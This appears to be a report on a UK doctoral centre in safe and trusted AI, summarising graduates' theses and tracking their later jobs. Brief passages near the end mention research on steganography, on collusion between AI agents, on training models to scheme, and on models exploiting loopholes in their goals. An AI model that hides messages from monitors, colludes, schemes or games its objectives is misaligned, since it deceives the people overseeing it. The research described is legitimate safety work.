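Most methods for making a model fair don't account for this. They add a "fairness constraint" to the training, which requires some rate to be equal, or nearly equal, for two groups. Jorgensen and colleagues tested five constraints on 100,000 simulated loan applicants, generated from 2003 American credit data. The applicants were 12% Black and 88% White, and the models received only each person's race and credit score. About 34% of the Black applicants would repay a loan. The table shows the gap between the groups, in percentage points, for a decision tree, one of four standard types of model in the study.

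| Constraint | What should be equal for both groups | Gap without constraint | Gap with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants approved | 49.40 | 0.45 |
| Equalised odds | Approval rates among people who would repay and among people who would default | 23.77 | 3.77 |
| Equality of opportunity | Approval rate among people who would repay | 23.77 | 1.88 |
| False positive rate parity | Approval rate among people who would default | 20.44 | 0.34 |
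| Error rate parity | Share of predictions that are wrong | 4.45 | 1.16 |

The constraints almost closed the gaps and lowered the decision tree's accuracy only from 88% to between 85% and 87%, which is a success by the usual standards. But four of the five left Black applicants with worse credit scores than the unconstrained model did, and demographic parity was the worst. The fifth, error rate parity, did about as well as having no constraint. White applicants gained about the same amount in every case.

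For example, suppose the bank approves 60% of White applicants and must therefore approve 60 out of every 100 Black applicants. Even if those 60 include all 34 who would repay, the other 26 will default. The 34 gain 2,550 points in total and the 26 lose 3,900, so the average over all 100 falls by 13.5 points.

The result depends on the assumed point values. When Jorgensen and colleagues set the average gain and average loss at 100 points each, which lowers the break-even chance of repayment to one half, only demographic parity reduced Black applicants' average score. Three other constraints still did worse than no constraint. With an average gain of 150 and an average loss of 75, the differences were smaller, but demographic parity was still the worst.

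Jorgensen and colleagues also trained models on eight artificial datasets with more Black applicants, more Black applicants who repay, or both. When they tested these models on applicants like those in the original data, training on the artificial data had helped most of the constrained models catch up with the unconstrained one, but not overtake it.

This way of measuring harm favours cautious lending. Jorgensen and colleagues left out the effects of being refused a loan, because banks rarely follow up the people they turn down. The results therefore omit the harm to someone who would have repaid, who may lose the chance to buy a home or start a business. The study is good evidence that equal approval rates can hurt the people they are meant to help, but it doesn't show which lending policy is best for them overall.

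### Counting the cost of each mistake

Jorgensen's thesis, *Mitigating Negative Impacts from Socio-Technical AI*, proposes cost-sensitive learning as an alternative. An ordinary model treats all errors as equally bad. In cost-sensitive learning, the developer gives each type of error a cost, and the model learns to keep the total low.

If approving a loan that defaults is twice as bad as refusing one that the borrower would have repaid, the expected cost of approving is 2(1 − p) and the expected cost of refusing is p. The model should therefore approve only when p is above two thirds, which is the same threshold as before because 150 is twice 75.

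In Jorgensen's experiments on financial data, this approach had better effects on disadvantaged groups than fairness constraints did. This is unsurprising if the costs given to the model match the harms the researcher then measures. In practice, someone has to set those costs, and a bank's losses from a default differ from the borrower's. The method also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If one group has lower credit scores because of past discrimination, the model may still refuse most of its members.

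Jorgensen's thesis also sorts methods for reducing bias by how much they make a model rely on protected characteristics such as race, and uses an immigration case study to show how these methods might break UK discrimination law. A method that relies heavily on race to correct a racial gap could itself count as direct discrimination.

### Social media, moral disagreement and explanations

Gausen's thesis is *Improving Transparency of Social Media Algorithms Using Agent-Based Modelling* (2025). An agent-based model simulates many individuals who each follow simple rules, such as when to share a post. Researchers can test different ranking algorithms on the same simulated users and compare what spreads, which outsiders can't do on a real platform. Suppose each person who sees a false story has a 15% chance of sharing it. If the algorithm shows each share to four people, it leads to 0.6 new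 shares on average and the story dies out, but if it shows each share to ten, that rises to 1.5 and the story spreads. The centre's list gives no findings for the thesis, and the value of a simulation like this depends on how closely its users behave like real ones.

Szabo's *Moral Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is about how a program should act when people disagree about ethics. One approach is to score each action under every moral theory and average the scores, giving more weight to theories that are more likely to be right. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Criado and colleagues, 2024) is about a problem with this approach called "fanaticism", in which a theory with little weight determines the result because its scores are extreme. If an action scores −1,000 under a theory with a weight of 1% and +1 under a theory with a weight of 99%, the average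 is about −9, so the program avoids an action that almost everyone accepts. Szabo's *Moral Uncertainty in Autonomous Agents* gives the example of a society where only a very small group considers abortion wrong, but AI agents might still treat it as wrong. Taking the middle score instead of the average would prevent this, but the program would then also ignore a minority that was right about a serious harm.

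Kopecka's *Preferences for AI Explanations* (2025) looks at how characteristics of the user and the robot affect which explanations people prefer. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck compared explanations based on a robot's beliefs ("I think the mop is in the cupboard"), its goals ("I want to clean the floor"), both, or neither. They measured how useful people found each type, not whether the explanations were accurate.

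### Three students without a listed thesis

Matt MacDermott, Luke Thorburn and Richard Willis have done related work, but there is no confirmation that they have finished their PhDs. Their absence from the centre's list proves little, since the list also omits Jorgensen and Avinash Kori, whose successful defences the centre announced in its news. An undated Knight-Georgetown Institute biography, *Luke Thorburn*, describes Thorburn as a final-year PhD student. The centre still called Willis a PhD student when it announced his next post, on a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

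MacDermott co-wrote the 2024 paper on intention and, before that, *Discovering Agents* (2022), which treats an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. His work on measuring goal-directedness treats agency as a matter of degree. He, James Fox, Lewis Hammond and others also won the best paper award at the 2023 TARK conference for a paper on games in which players forget things. In a standard puzzle that shows why forgetting matters, a driver needs the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he takes the right one a quarter of the time.

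Thorburn studies how recommender systems, which choose what people see online, can make conflict worse. He has worked on "bridging" systems, which favour content that appeals to people who usually disagree. Suppose there are two political camps of equal size. If 95% of one camp and 35% of the other like one post, while 60% of each camp like another, a ranking by total likes puts the first post higher. A bridging system could instead rank each post by its support in the camp that likes it less, which would put the second post higher, with 60% against 35%. Thorburn also worked with Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli and Benedikt Brückner on SHAPE, a framework for judging when it is ethical to influence people.

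Willis works on social dilemmas, in which each agent does best by being selfish but all would do better if they all cooperated. Suppose an agent loses 2 points by helping and its partner gains 3. Neither has a reason to help, although both would gain a point if they both did. One remedy is to make each agent give part of its score to the other. If the share is s, an agent that helps loses 2(1 − s) and gains 3s, so helping is in its interest once s is above 40%.

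## Where did the graduates go?

By August 2026 the centre had publicly named 17 graduates. Ten are on the STAI CDT thesis list, and the centre interviewed two more, Jorgensen and Kori, after their vivas. The other five appeared on an alumni panel in July 2026 (STAI CDT, 2026). That source lists one of them as "Richard Wallis", but the post is clearly Willis's. Matt MacDermott also graduated, bringing the total to 18. His Coefficient Giving staff biography, *Matt MacDermott*, lists a completed PhD at Imperial, and Imperial College London's *Matt MacDermott* shows that he did it as part of the STAI CDT.

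Of the 18, six went into research posts at universities or institutes, three joined companies, and two work for AI safety organisations or their funders. Alex Jackson's funder is public but his employer isn't. The centre has not published the destinations of the other six, though some of them may have public profiles elsewhere.

Several graduates started their next job before their viva, so "first post" in the table means the first job a graduate is known to have held at the end of the PhD or afterwards, excluding internships and placements.

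| Graduate | Cohort | First post | Latest confirmed post | Type of employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Henriksen | 2019 | Safe Intelligence | Same, December 2023 | Start-up |
| Aamal Hussain | 2019 | Unknown | Latent Technology, 2025 | Company |
| Sophia Kalanovska | 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hana Kopecka | 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Joseph Pober | 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
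| Nandi Schoots | 2019 | Postdoc, Oxford | Same, undated | University |
| Jazon Szabo | 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anna Gausen | 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mackenzie Jorgensen | 2020 | Alan Turing Institute, November 2024 | Same, July 2025 | Research institute |
| Fabrizio Russo | 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Francis Rhys Ward | 2020 | Unclear | Research director, Arrow, undated | AI safety non-profit |
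| Richard Willis | 2020 | Postdoc, June 2025 | Same, July 2026 | University |
| Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli | 2021 | Postdoc abroad | Same, July 2026 | Academic, not named |
| Benedikt Brückner | 2021 | Start-up, not named | Same, July 2026 | Start-up |
| Matt MacDermott | 2021 | LawZero | Coefficient Giving, since January 2026 | Grant-maker |
| Madeleine Waller | 2021 | Postdoc | Same, July 2026 | Academic, not named |
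| Alex Jackson | Unknown | ARIA-funded project | Same, July 2026 | Unknown |
| Avinash Kori | Unknown | Postdoc, Imperial | Same, August 2025 | University |

According to published figures, the first three cohorts had at least 32 members, so at least 14 have no confirmed graduation. One of them is Luke Thorburn, who is listed as a final-year student in his Knight-Georgetown Institute biography. According to the same biography, he has consulted for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and advised Meta on aligning AI systems. An undated page from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University lists him as a research fellow at the AI & Democracy Foundation and a PhD student.

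### Universities and research institutes

Willis's job is the best documented. The STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025) announced that he would start in June 2025 on a project about how AI assistants behave when their users' interests conflict with other people's. Yali Du, one of the centre's supervisors, leads the project. The UK AI Security Institute funds it as one of 20 projects in its Systemic AI Safety Grants programme, but does not employ Willis.

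The project places language models in the social dilemmas Willis studied in his PhD. In his example, an assistant booking a doctor's appointment could take the earliest slot or leave it for someone who may be more urgently ill. If every assistant takes the earliest slot, patients will be seen in the order they asked, however ill they are. Willis is particularly concerned about competition, because a developer whose assistant gives way to strangers may lose customers to one whose assistant never does.

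The main product will be a set of tests that developers can run on their own models. Someone will have to decide what counts as a good result. That isn't obvious even in the appointment example, because an assistant usually can't know how ill the other patients are.

Schoots is a postdoc in Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, funds her post, according to MATS's *Nandi Schoots*, a profile from a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Nandi Schoots* lists her in its class of 2024, but the centre dates her thesis to 2025, so she may have started the post before she finished her PhD. She works on controlling models before and during training. Her other interests include steganography (hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary) and collusion between AI agents.

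Dylan Cope of the 2019 cohort may also have moved to Oxford. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) lists Oxford as his first affiliation and King's as his second, but the centre has not announced a viva, so he is not in the table. The paper is about working out what agents' messages mean by watching what the agents do. In one example, a speaker tells a listener which square of a four-by-four grid to go to. An observer sees the message "0011" and then sees the listener move right, right and up. If the listener wastes no moves, the goal must be in the top three rows of the two right-hand columns, which leaves six of the 16 squares. Seeing the same message used again can narrow this down further.

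Kori stayed at Imperial. His thesis was on object-centric learning, which trains a network to represent a scene as separate objects and not just as patterns. In the STAI CDT's *Avinash Kori on his research, PhD highlights and what's next* (2025), he said a prize fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council would pay for another 12 months of this work. He planned to apply for faculty posts and fellowships after that. Those 12 months should now be over, and his next post is unknown.

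The centre has said less about its other two postdocs. Bezou-Vrakatseli told the 2026 panel about working abroad, and Waller described postdoctoral research as a stepping stone to exploring different fields. The centre's account does not name either postdoc's institution.

Jorgensen went to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. She started in November 2024, according to her online CV, *Mackenzie Jorgensen*, just after her four funded years ended and eight months before King's awarded her PhD. She joined the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU-funded project. She told the STAI CDT (2025) that her team studies how people oversee AI systems already in use, and whether the law allows certain interventions based on a system's uncertainty. For example, a system might give officials no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.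 If its predictions are uncertain more often for one ethnic group, members of that group will be treated differently from everyone else, and a safety measure could lead to discrimination.

### Start-ups and other companies

By December 2023, Henriksen was working full-time at Safe Intelligence, an Imperial spin-out that works on making machine learning robust. He told the STAI CDT (2023) that he would research new methods and implement them. He has in mind robustness to disturbances such as background noise, changes in light and a deteriorating sensor. For instance, a factory that uses cameras to find faulty parts would want to know whether the system will still work when a lens gets dirty.

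This is very close to his PhD work on verification, training and repair, all of which a commercial customer could use. His interview is three years old, so he may have changed jobs since.

Brückner, who also worked on verifying neural networks, has joined a start-up that the centre didn't name. He told the 2026 panel how clients' needs shape the research there, and how this differs from academic work.

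Hussain's job is known only from his affiliation in *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which lists him at Latent Technology in London. The paper extends his thesis work to networks whose links form at random, with simulations of up to 200 agents. Because it continues his PhD research, it reveals little about what he does for the company.

None of the 18 has a confirmed job at a large AI developer or an industrial research lab. As a student, though, Gausen developed a classification of the harms that language models could do to workers at Microsoft Research, and worked on modelling disinformation at Logically AI, according to the STAI CDT's *Anna Gausen*.

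The centre is trying to open this route. At its 2026 retreat, a team from the "Formal" group at the chip company Arm advised students on applying for industrial jobs. Chip makers have long used formal methods to prove that designs are correct, so training in logic and verification should be directly useful in this industry.

### AI safety organisations

Ward is research director of Arrow, a new AI safety non-profit in London, according to MATS's *Francis Rhys Ward*. The projects he offers to supervise through MATS are close to his thesis on deception. In one, researchers would train models to scheme to understand the behaviour. In another, they would study how training a model to have a certain character affects its tendency to exploit loopholes in its goals. He also offers policy projects, such as collecting the public information on how AI companies monitor their most advanced models.

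The same profile lists, without dates, earlier work at AISI and several non-profits, including LawZero, Redwood Research and GovAI. Ward has worked on the risks of advanced AI since 2019, the year before he joined the centre, so some of these jobs may have come before or during his PhD.

MacDermott, who wrote the 2024 paper on intention with Ward, was a research scientist at LawZero too. In January 2026 he moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds safety research, as an associate programme officer for technical AI safety.

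### Government funding and student placements

No graduate is confirmed as a current government employee. The closest case is Ward, who spent time at AISI, but the dates are not given. It is not confirmed whether Gausen has joined AISI or where else she may have gone.

Jackson's project has funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to support high-risk research. He spoke to the 2026 panel about both securing the money and carrying out the work, which suggests he helped win the grant. The STAI CDT account doesn't identify the project or his employer. ARIA funds research in other organisations, so he could be at a university, a company or a non-profit.

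Jorgensen worked inside government while she was a student. The STAI CDT's *Mackenzie Jorgensen on her internship* (2023) describes six months at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Her CV lists five months, between February and July 2022, at about two days a week, which is a little over 40 working days, or about two months of full-time work.

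It still seems to have shaped what she did next. One of her two projects there looked at how organisations can collect data on people's race, sex and other characteristics to check their algorithms for bias. The other asked which methods of reducing bias are legal under UK and EU law, and involved talking to barristers and officials. She planned to use the second project in her thesis, which does discuss discrimination law, and to look for a postdoc combining AI, ethics and policy. Her job at the Turing fits that description.

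Other graduates had placements that could be mistaken for jobs. According to STAI CDT news items, Gausen and Waller joined the Turing's Enrichment Scheme for PhD students in 2023/24, and Bezou-Vrakatseli joined in 2024/25. Kopecka held a Digital Humanism Fellowship at the Institute for Human Sciences while still a student.

### How reliable are the totals?

Six of the 18 graduates (33%) are known to have taken research posts, but the destinations of seven others are unknown. If all seven also took research posts, the share would be 72%. The share who joined companies is between 17% and 56%.

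Edinburgh's centre in Biomedical AI, which also recruited from 2019 to 2023, has published more complete figures. AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations* gives 42% in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare as of autumn 2025. It gives no headcount, but the percentages would fit 19 people. Of the 11 STAI CDT graduates whose type of employer is known, 55% took research posts and 27% joined companies. The share in research is close to Edinburgh's 53% for academia and research organisations together.

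The centre's choice of whom to feature affects these numbers. It published the destinations of eight people, counting Jackson, and five of them took research posts. Recent graduates in postdocs are an obvious choice for a retreat panel because they can spare the time and have something useful to tell current students. Neither Ward nor MacDermott was among the eight, so anyone relying on the centre's news would conclude that no graduate had gone to an AI safety organisation.

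Searching beyond the centre's pages introduces a different bias. Universities, non-profits and funders often publish staff biographies, and researchers list their affiliations on papers. A graduate who joined a bank or a software company might have no such public record, so the share working in industry could well be higher among the six graduates whose destinations are unknown than among the rest.

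Destinations are also unknown most often for the graduates with the longest careers. They are unknown for four of the seven graduates from 2019, two of the five from 2020 and none of the four from 2021, three of whom were on the 2026 panel. Most of the known posts are first jobs, and MacDermott's move between employers is the only one with a confirmed date.
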